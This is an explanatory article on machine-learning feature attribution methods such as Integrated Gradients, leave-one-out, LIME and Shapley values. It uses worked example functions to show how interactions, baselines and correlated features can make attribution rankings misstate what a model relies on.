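# Feature attribution: how masking and single-feature scores can misstate what a model relies on

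## What attribution methods compute and what faithfulness means

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. A model computes an output, such as a probability, from a set of features, which may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. An attribution gives each feature a number meant to measure how much it mattered to that output. People want attributions because a large model has too many parameters for anyone to understand it by reading them.

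Zeiler and Fergus (2013) give an early example with images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The map of these drops in the probability of "Pomeranian" is an attribution, and its values are highest on the face.

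*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words that carried weight in one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The paper also illustrates attribution for tabular data with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and "no fatigue" gets a negative score, as evidence against flu.

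Each of these lists is a local explanation, meaning that it covers a single prediction. A global explanation scores features by their importance to the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the two can disagree, since a feature that matters greatly across the dataset may have no effect on a particular prediction, and vice versa.

### The main families of method

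In this section, $f$ is the model, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the single number under study (usually the score of one class), and $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, a stand-in value or reference input for features treated as absent, such as black pixels, zeros, an average or a special mask token. Masking, or removal, means replacing some features with the baseline to imitate their absence. A substitute is necessary because most models require a value for every feature.

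**Gradient.** The simplest score is the slope of the output with respect to the feature:

$$a_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to draw saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that bear on a given class. Their reasoning, restated in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), is that a curved function is approximately linear near a given input, $f(x)\approx w^{T}x+b$, and the gradient supplies the weights $w$. A large score therefore means that the output is sensitive to small changes in that feature. In a language model, each word enters as an embedding, a long vector of numbers, so the user must also decide how to combine the gradients for those numbers into one score per word.

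**Gradient times input.** Practitioners who debug a linear model habitually look at each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, since those products are what the model adds up. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient, which gives

$$a_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For a linear model, gradient times input is exactly the feature's share of the sum. For a nonlinear model, it extrapolates from the slope at a single point, and that slope may be unrepresentative. In their one-feature example, $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give $x$ a score of zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output.

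**Integrated Gradients.** The remedy in the same paper is to average the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels at what seemed to be lesions, and were positive around the rim and negative inside. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer required, "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, which makes sense, but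 the name "charles" counted towards yes/no.

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness: the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Completeness holds because the slopes, each multiplied by the distance its feature travels, add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. Take $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley value described below splits it equally. Both lists are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective, though they argued that their method was the only one of its class to treat interchangeable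 features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

The user chooses the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, and they suggest a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text. Unlike a black image, which could be a real photograph, the all-zero embedding does not correspond to any word.

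**Leave-one-out, or occlusion.** Mask one feature, keep the rest, and take the difference:

$$a_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ replaced by }x_i')$$

The grey square works this way, with a patch of pixels as the feature. A positive score means that the output fell without the patch, and a negative score means that it rose. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) suggests that regions with negative scores may contain objects of a confusable class. The size of the patch is also a choice. The same appendix compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) does the equivalent for language models by zeroing out one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

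**LIME.** The method of Ribeiro and colleagues masks many features at once, in random combinations, and fits a simple model to the results. Give every feature a switch $z_i$, equal to 1 if the feature is kept and 0 if it is masked, and write $x_z$ for the input that results. LIME then looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl(f(x_z)-a_0-\sum_{i}a_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

where the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for masked inputs that stay close to the original, and a cap limits how many coefficients may differ from zero. The score $a_i$ is roughly the change in output that goes with switching feature $i$ on, averaged over the sampled combinations. For images the switches control superpixels, contiguous patches of similar colour, and LIME greys out those that are off.

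**Shapley values and SHAP.** In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a model, the features are the members. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$a_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

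If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ arrives. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Shapley's rule is the only one that is complete, gives interchangeable features equal scores, gives zero to a feature that never changes the output, and, when two games are added together, gives each feature the sum of its scores in the two games. Calculating the values exactly requires evaluating $2^d$ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for this at about 20 features, which already requires over a million subsets.

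The formula leaves $v(S)$ undefined, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, fills the gap with a conditional expectation:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)$$

$v(S)$ is the average prediction over cases that share the known values. That average is hard to estimate, so the practical version, Kernel SHAP, assumes that the features are independent and fills in the unknown ones with values drawn from background data. It also saves time by running LIME's regression with a particular set of weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the solution gives the Shapley values.

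**Permutation importance.** This method, which goes back to Leo Breiman's work of 2001, is global. Shuffle one column of a dataset, so that each row receives some other row's value for feature $i$, and see how much worse the model performs:

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(f(X^{(i)}),Y\bigr)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(f(X),Y\bigr)$$

Here $Y$ is the true answer, $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error) and $X^{(i)}$ is the row with its shuffled value. A score of zero means the model predicts just as well with the column shuffled.

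Much of this variety disappears if the model is linear, with weights $w_i$. Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and LIME without its cap then all return $w_i(x_i-x_i')$ when they share a fixed baseline. They differ when features interact, meaning that two or more have an effect only jointly. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give one half to each feature. Leave-one-out gives 1 to each, because masking either feature makes the product zero. Its scores total 2 although the output rose by only 1, so it is not complete. Changing only the baseline, to $(1,0)$, changes the Integrated Gradients scores to 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

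### Three choices in every removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 methods, including leave-one-out, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, can be described by the same three choices: how to remove features, which output to measure, and how to summarise the changes. The choices are independent, and the paper builds more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

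| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros or a grey patch | One prediction | Drop when one feature goes |
| LIME (images) | A default value such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| Kernel SHAP | Values drawn from the data | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation importance | Values drawn from the data | Loss over a dataset | Drop when one feature goes |
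| Feature ablation | Retraining without the feature | Loss over a dataset | Drop when one feature goes |

Removal has the most options. Besides those in the table, one can blur part of an image or have a separate generative model fill it in with plausible content. Covert and colleagues regard blurring as incomplete removal because a large shape, such as a mountain, remains visible. Retraining differs from the other options because its scores come from comparing two models, and the new model's predictions are not those of the model the user set out to explain.

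The output may be a probability, its log-odds, or a loss. The choice matters because a loss depends on the true answer. A feature that pushes a prediction strongly in the wrong direction has a large effect on the probability and increases the loss. A language model assigns probabilities to thousands of possible next words, so Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh score each token by how much it makes the predicted word more likely relative to one specified alternative.

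Dropping one feature at a time needs only one masked input per feature, but it ignores what happens when several are missing together. The Shapley value accounts for every combination of features, but computing it exactly requires a masked input for each combination. Some methods search for a small set of features that can keep the output high by itself, instead of returning scores.

All of these methods except retraining run the model on inputs that nobody collected. A photograph with a grey square in it, or a sentence with words missing, may be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data. The same problem is harder to see in tables. If two columns always hold equal values, masking one of them with a fixed baseline produces a row that could never occur, as Sarpong and Commey note, yet the model still returns a number for it. Sundararajan and colleagues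 warned in 2017 that a score may drop after masking only because the network was not trained on such images. A systematic shift in predictions caused by masking is called missingness bias.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual standard for comparing attributions is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. They add in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

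They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because it encourages the judge to rely on the model without justification.

Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Human-marked "correct"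 highlights should play no part either, because a good method must also explain the predictions that a model gets wrong for reasons no human would give.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace it to a few assumptions. One is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so their explanations should match. Another is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. A third, which underlies most tests of attributions, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. If so, erasing the top-scoring words should change the prediction. Deletion and insertion curves rest on the same idea. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this third assumption, and it fails even for the product $x_1x_2$.

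Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, applied the assumption about similar inputs without masking anything. They gave multilingual models English sentences and their translations, matched up the words, and correlated their attribution scores. Gradient times input reached a correlation of 0.72 when they reduced each word's vector of scores to its length (the square root of the summed squares), but only 0.06 when they took the mean. This choice moved the method from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. The methods that did best on this test were also not the ones that agreed best with human highlights, so plausibility and faithfulness differed in measurement as well as in definition. One limit of the test is that a method could be wrong in the same way across languages and still do well.

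Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any summary shorter than the model loses something. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different proxies for it rest on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models.

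### Four questions behind one list

Part of the trouble is that "what the model does" can mean several things. Someone who looks at an attribution may want to know any of the following:

1. What does the output depend on at this input?
2. What would change the output?
3. Which features predict the target in the world?
4. Which subset of features suffices for the output?

The newsgroup classifier shows that these questions can have different answers. Its output for an atheist's post depends partly on the word "Posting". Deleting that word might not change the classification, since "Host" and "Re" may be enough to maintain it, and adding a new word might change it instead. "Posting" predicted atheism in the training data but does not in the world at large, and when Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. To find out whether "Posting"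 alone is enough to produce the classification, one would have to run the model on just that word.

A model can ignore a good predictor or rely on a bad one, so its attributions may not show what matters in the world. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful attribution for a model trained on it should give the ID a high score, but that score would carry no medical information. Attributions also may not show what would happen if something about the patient changed. Changing a number in the input shows how the model responds, but changing the corresponding thing in the patient's life may change other features too. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which few users state.

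One list of scores cannot answer all four questions, though people often read it as if it did. Two small models show why. Let both features be 1, with a baseline of 0 for each. The first model is the product $x_1x_2$, which outputs 1 only if both features are present. The second is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which outputs 1 if at least one is. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature a score of one half in both models, and the list is complete in each case. But masking a single feature changes the output only in the first model, and a single feature is enough to produce an output of 1 only in the second.

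## Why features with large individual effects come out on top: small worked functions

We need to separate what a feature does by itself from what features do only together to see how a method assigns one half to each feature in both $x_1x_2$ and $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$.

### Individual and joint effects

Statisticians make this separation with functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance), which writes a function as a sum of pieces:

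$$f(x)=f_\varnothing+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the output with every feature absent. The piece $f_i$ is the individual effect (or main effect) of feature $i$, which doesn't depend on any other feature. The remaining pieces are interactions, or joint effects, and each one holds only what the smaller pieces leave over. With $v(S)$ again standing for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the pieces at a given input are

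$$f_i=v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing),\qquad f_{ij}=v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\varnothing)$$

and so on for larger sets.

The pieces depend on how one removes features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three methods, which replace absent features with a fixed baseline, with an average over the data, or with an average over cases that share the known values. Each method gives one definite set of pieces, but switching methods, or even just moving the baseline, can turn a joint effect into individual ones. For $3bc$ at $b=c=1$, a baseline of 0 gives individual effects of 0 and a joint effect of 3. If the baseline is one half, the two individual effects and the joint effect are all 0.75. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box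 Models*, mention that when other researchers moved the individual effects out of the interaction terms of a model of patient records, the apparent relationship between blood urea nitrogen and the prediction changed significantly.

An attribution has one number for each of the $d$ features, while the full expansion can have $2^d$ pieces. If there are no interactions, the individual effects are the attribution, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that the function can then be split in only one way. If there are interactions, a method must either drop them or divide them among individual features, and the function doesn't determine how to divide them. Tan and colleagues write that no unique additive explanation can perfectly characterise such a function.

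In the product $3bc$, the credit each feature gets depends on which one changes first. When $b$ and $c$ both go from 0 to 1, the product stays at 0 until the second feature changes, so that feature gets credit for the whole rise from 0 to 3. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) writes out both attributions for a general product and notes that both are exact. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) uses the same function, $3x_1x_2$, to argue that one can't measure the influence of $x_1$ without either fixing $x_2$ or averaging over it.

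### A product next to a separate feature

Now add a feature that acts alone:

$$f=2a+3bc$$

Let all three features be 1, with a baseline of 0, so the output is 5 and the baseline output is 0. The individual effect of $a$ is 2, the joint effect of $b$ and $c$ is 3, and every other term in the expansion is 0.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to the baseline | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
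| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Adding $b$ or $c$ alone to the baseline leaves the product at zero. As with $x_1x_2$, leave-one-out assigns the full joint effect to each feature, while the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divide it equally between them. Feature $a$ scores 2 in every row but ranks first in two rows and last in the third.

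Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking. With a baseline of one half for every feature, the Shapley values are 1 for $a$ and 1.125 each for $b$ and $c$, so $a$ falls from first place to last without any change in the model, the input or the method.

One might hope to settle the matter by checking which ranking predicts the model's behaviour best. Deletion and insertion curves are the usual check. A good deletion order makes the output fall quickly as features are removed, and a good insertion order makes it rise quickly as features are added to the baseline. Since $b$ and $c$ are interchangeable, there are only three orders to compare:

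| Order | Output after each removal | Output after each addition |
|---|---|---|
| $a,b,c$ | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 5 |
| $b,a,c$ | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 5 |
| $b,c,a$ | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 5 |

The best deletion order starts with $b$ (or $c$), and the best insertion order starts with $a$. The leave-one-out ranking, $b,c,a$, starts with the right removal but has the worst deletion curve overall, because leave-one-out measures $c$ with $b$ still in place, and once $b$ is gone, removing $c$ does nothing.

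There is also no ranking that picks the best set of features to keep at every size. The best single feature is $a$, which gives an output of 2, while each of the others gives 0. The best pair is $b$ and $c$, which gives 3, while any pair that includes $a$ gives 2. A ranking that puts $a$ first always has $a$ in its top two, so it cannot pick $b$ and $c$ as the pair to keep.

The conflict between insertion and deletion also appears in trained models. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) ranked features for decision trees trained on nine datasets, using several versions of the Shapley value that weight small and large feature sets differently. The version with the best insertion score often did not have the best deletion score.

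### One feature standing in for another

Redundancy produces a different pattern. Let

$$f=a+4\max(b,c)$$

again with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 5. Removing $b$ changes nothing because $c$ keeps the maximum at 1, and the same holds the other way round. Leave-one-out therefore gives $(1,0,0)$, and the feature responsible for a fifth of the output comes out as the only one that matters. The Shapley value gives $(1,2,2)$. Integrated Gradients has no definite answer, since the straight line from the baseline runs exactly along the crease where $b=c$ and the slope of the maximum is undefined.

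In the expansion, $b$ and $c$ each have an individual effect of 4, and their joint effect is $-4$, which cancels the double counting. Leave-one-out adds the whole $-4$ to each feature's individual effect and gets 0. The Shapley value adds half of it and gets 2. So a feature with a large individual effect can still rank low under leave-one-out if another feature is redundant with it.

The deletion curve favours the Shapley ranking here, but only after the first step. Removing $b$, then $c$, then $a$ produces outputs of 5, 1 and 0. Removing $a$ first produces 4, 4 and 0, which looks better after one removal but much worse after two. For insertion, the best order is $b,a,c$, with outputs of 4, 5 and 5. This order places $a$ between $b$ and $c$, which have equal Shapley values, so no ranking by Shapley values would produce it.

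Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describe the same two failures for importance across a whole dataset. If two perfectly correlated features both predict the target well, dropping one feature at a time will make both look unimportant. If two features are informative only in combination, testing one at a time will underrate both. Their method, SAGE, applies the Shapley value to the reduction in the model's loss so that every subset of features counts.

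### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the extreme case of features that matter only in combination. Its output is 1 if exactly one of $b$ and $c$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two features are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and removing a feature means averaging over its possible values.

The average output is one half when neither feature is known. It stays at one half when only $b$ is known, because $c$ is equally likely to match it or not, and the same is true when only $c$ is known. Both individual effects are therefore zero, and anyone who screens features one at a time would discard both, although the pair determines the output completely. At $b=1$, $c=0$, the output is 1, and the rise of one half over the average is entirely a joint effect. Adding one feature gives $(0,0)$, the Shapley value gives $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and leave-one-out gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.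 *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives exact formulas for the individual and joint effects in models like this one, whose features take a limited number of values, and divides each joint effect equally among its features to obtain Shapley values.

With $b=c=1$ and a fixed baseline of 0 for both features, the output is 0 at the input and at the baseline. Each individual effect is 1 and the joint effect is $-2$, so both Shapley values are zero. These values are complete, because they sum to the difference between the two outputs, but they make the features look irrelevant even though the output depends entirely on them. Leave-one-out gives $-1$ to each, because removing either feature raises the output to 1.

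### Why individual effects count in full

All of these results follow from one identity. When feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of features that are already present, the output changes by

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=f_i+\sum_{\varnothing\ne T\subseteq S}f_{T\cup\{i\}}$$

The change from adding feature $i$ to $S$ always includes the individual effect $f_i$, but it includes a joint effect only if all of the feature's partners in that effect are already in $S$. A method that averages these changes over many contexts therefore counts the individual effect in full and weights each joint effect by how often all the partners are present.

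The methods differ in that proportion. Adding one feature to the baseline never has the partners present, so joint effects get a weight of 0. Leave-one-out always has them present, so joint effects get a weight of 1 for every member. In the random order of arrival behind the Shapley value, a feature in a group of $t$ arrives after all its partners with probability $1/t$, and so

$$a_i=f_i+\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ge 2}\frac{f_T}{|T|}$$

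where $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write this out for three features: each gets its own effect, half of both pair effects it takes part in, and a third of the three-way effect. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that came out of the study of voting, averages over all subsets equally. Each partner is then present half the time, and the three-way effect gets a weight of only a quarter.

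The more inputs share a joint effect, the smaller each one's score. Exclusive-or can be extended to ten fair inputs, with an output of 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any nine leaves the average output at one half, so the only nonzero effect is the joint effect of all ten. When the output is 1, that effect is one half and each input gets a Shapley value of 0.05. If we add $0.2a$ to the model, where $a$ is another fair input and equals 1, its individual effect is 0.1, twice the score of any of the ten. So $a$ ranks first, even though flipping it would change the output by only 0.2 and flipping any of the others would change it by 1.

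Fumagalli and colleagues found shifts of this kind in trained models. A language model that rates film reviews from $-1$ to 1 gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, against a baseline of 0.54. Adding "but" alone to the baseline lowered the score. Its Shapley value and leave-one-out score were still positive, because "but" had strong positive joint effects with "bad" and with "enjoyable". In a model of California house prices, median income explained almost none of the variance in the predictions by itself, but a large share together with its interactions, particularly those with latitude and longitude. Similarly, in simulated genetic data, importance measures find the genes that act independently but give conflicting results for those that act jointly.

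### When the ranking is right

If a function has no interactions, every method in the tables above returns the individual effects, and ranking by them is best at every size. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that sorting the features of an additive function by their contributions maximises the area under the insertion curve. For other functions, they show that ranking by Shapley values is equivalent to fitting an additive function to $v$ by weighted least squares and sorting by its coefficients, so the quality of the ranking depends on how well that function fits.

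Some interactions between features don't change which feature ranks first. Any method that averages a feature's contributions over contexts gives a score between the smallest and the largest of them. If the smallest contribution of $a$ exceeds the largest contribution of $b$, every such method ranks $a$ above $b$. In $2a+3bc$, $a$ always contributes 2 and $b$ contributes between 0 and 3, so their ranking depends on the method. In $2a+1.5bc$, $b$ never contributes more than 1.5, so all these methods rank $a$ first. Here $a$ is also the best feature to remove first, the best single feature and a member of the best pair.

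In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on six tabular datasets and tried to reconstruct their outputs from individual and pair effects alone. The reconstructions captured more than 80% of the variance in the outputs on every dataset. For models that predict income from census records, individual effects alone captured 91% of the variance with boosted decision trees and 94% with a neural network. This suggests that feature rankings for such models will often be roughly right. The evidence is weaker for a single prediction, because a model can be nearly additive across a dataset and still depend on an interaction in an unusual case. The study did not include images or text.

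The scores themselves give no warning. Consider

$$g=0.5b+0.5c+2ab+2ac$$

With all features at 1 and a baseline of 0, $g$ outputs 5 and has Shapley values of $(2,1.5,1.5)$, both the same as for $2a+3bc$. But $a$ has no effect alone in $g$, and the best insertion order starts with $b$ or $c$. Li and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with three or more features. One can divide the possible orders into at least two groups such that, for any function and any chosen group, some change to the function moves its best insertion order into that group without changing any Shapley value.

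### Splitting evenly or by weight

The best argument for an even split comes from cases where someone must account for a total. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with banks that have to explain why a loss forecast differs from the previous one. An analyst can switch the inputs from their old values to their new ones one at a time and record each change in the forecast. The changes add up to the whole gap in any order, but each input's share depends on the order, which is arbitrary. Averaging the shares over all orders removes that dependence and keeps the total the same. In $3bc$, nothing distinguishes $b$ from $c$, so any unequal split would need a reason from outside the function. Sometimes there is such a reason, and *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lets users require that some features come before others or give them different priorities.

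Symmetry between $b$ and $c$ does not settle how they should rank against $a$, however. For that, it matters how much weight each context gets. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, group a feature's contributions by the number of features already present. In $2a+3bc$ the average contributions are:

| Features already present | $a$ | $b$ or $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

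The Shapley value is the plain average of each column. Kwon and Zou argue that equal weights are needed only to make the scores add up to the output, which is unnecessary for a ranking. WeightedSHAP instead tries a set of weightings and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. In this example, putting half the weight on the middle row and half on the last raises $b$ and $c$ to 2.25, above $a$.

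The experiments measure recovery error, which is the sum of the gaps between the full prediction and the predictions made as features are revealed in order of their scores. In a simulation with a linear model and 100 features, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, the total error was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. Leave-one-out ordered the features better than the Shapley value but was the hardest to estimate from data, which is why the mixture, WeightedSHAP, did best. Since a linear model has no interactions, the differences between contexts must come from the correlations. This version of removal averages over cases that share the known values, so a known feature also carries information about the unknown ones.

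By this measure WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value, because equal weights are among the 13 weightings it chooses from, so its results on other measures are more informative. On a dataset of fraudulent and normal transactions, its 14 highest-ranked features were enough to separate the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.995 out of 1. The Shapley ranking did not reach that level with any number of features. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure for attributions. A weighting chosen for one purpose may also be poor for another, as happened with the trees in *TreeGrad-Ranker*.

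Changing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem either. In $2a+3bc$, different weights can give $b$ and $c$ any score between 0 and 3, but the two scores are always equal, so no choice of weights picks out both the best single feature and the best pair. Li and colleagues dropped the requirement that the scores for a sum of two functions equal the sum of the scores for each, and fitted additive functions with other penalties for error. One of their alternatives had the best insertion score on 10 of 12 datasets, sometimes by a tiny margin, but no single method was best throughout. A method that reports interactions can show both the best single feature and the best pair by listing 2 for $a$ and 3 for $b$ and $c$ as a pair.

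## Correlated features: explaining the model or explaining the data

Features can affect one another's scores even in a model without interactions, because they may be correlated in the data. The scores then depend on how one fills in the features treated as absent. Marginal filling draws their values from the data without regard to the features that stay. Conditional filling draws only values that fit the ones that stay. If $S$ is the set of kept features and $\bar S$ the rest,

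$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)$$

Marginal and conditional filling give the same result when the features are independent. Researchers also call marginal filling interventional or off-manifold, and conditional filling observational or on-manifold, where the manifold is the region in which real data lie. SHAP's definition uses conditional filling, but Kernel SHAP approximates it with marginal filling. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular version for tree models, use marginal filling by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Conditional filling is harder because it requires estimating the distribution of the missing features for every set of features one might keep.

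### Two copies of one feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers a model, $f=x_1$, that uses only one of two identical features. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The output at $(1,1)$ is 1 and the average output is one half, so the difference to divide between the two features is one half.

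| Features kept | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |

With marginal filling, $x_2$ scores zero because the model never uses it. With conditional filling, it still gets half the credit because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$.

Marginal filling has a different problem because it creates inputs that never occur. When one feature stays at 1, half of the filled-in inputs are $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. This causes no problem for $f$, but it does for $g=6x_1-5x_2$, which gives the same output as $f$ on every real input. No test on real data can distinguish the two models, but $g$ outputs 6 and $-5$ on the impossible inputs, so its marginal Shapley values are $(3,-2.5)$. Its conditional values are still $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$.

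Fumagalli and colleagues give a formula that shows where the extra credit comes from. For a linear model with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and normally distributed features with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the individual effect of feature $i$ under conditional filling is

$$f_i=\Bigl(\beta_i+\beta_j\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_i)}\Bigr)(x_i-\mu_i)$$

With marginal filling, only $\beta_i$ remains in the bracket. The second term, which drops out, is the other feature's weight multiplied by how much that feature tends to change when feature $i$ does. In a simulation with four features and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, a feature with no role in the true function had as large an individual effect as the other three.

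### The case for marginal filling

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature in the world from the entry that the model receives. The output depends only on the entries, so the entries cause it, regardless of the causal relationships in the world. Finding the effect of some entries therefore means setting them and letting the others vary as they usually do, which is marginal filling. Conditional filling treats setting $x_1$ to 1 as if it were evidence about $x_2$. On this view, Kernel SHAP's approximation was right, and researchers who try to improve it with better conditional estimates make it worse.

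Janzing and colleagues supported the argument by computing both kinds of score for linear models on simulated data and on motion data from smartphones. They took the true contribution of a feature to be its weight times its distance from the mean, and the scores from marginal filling came much closer to it. But that quantity is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so they assumed the definition in dispute.

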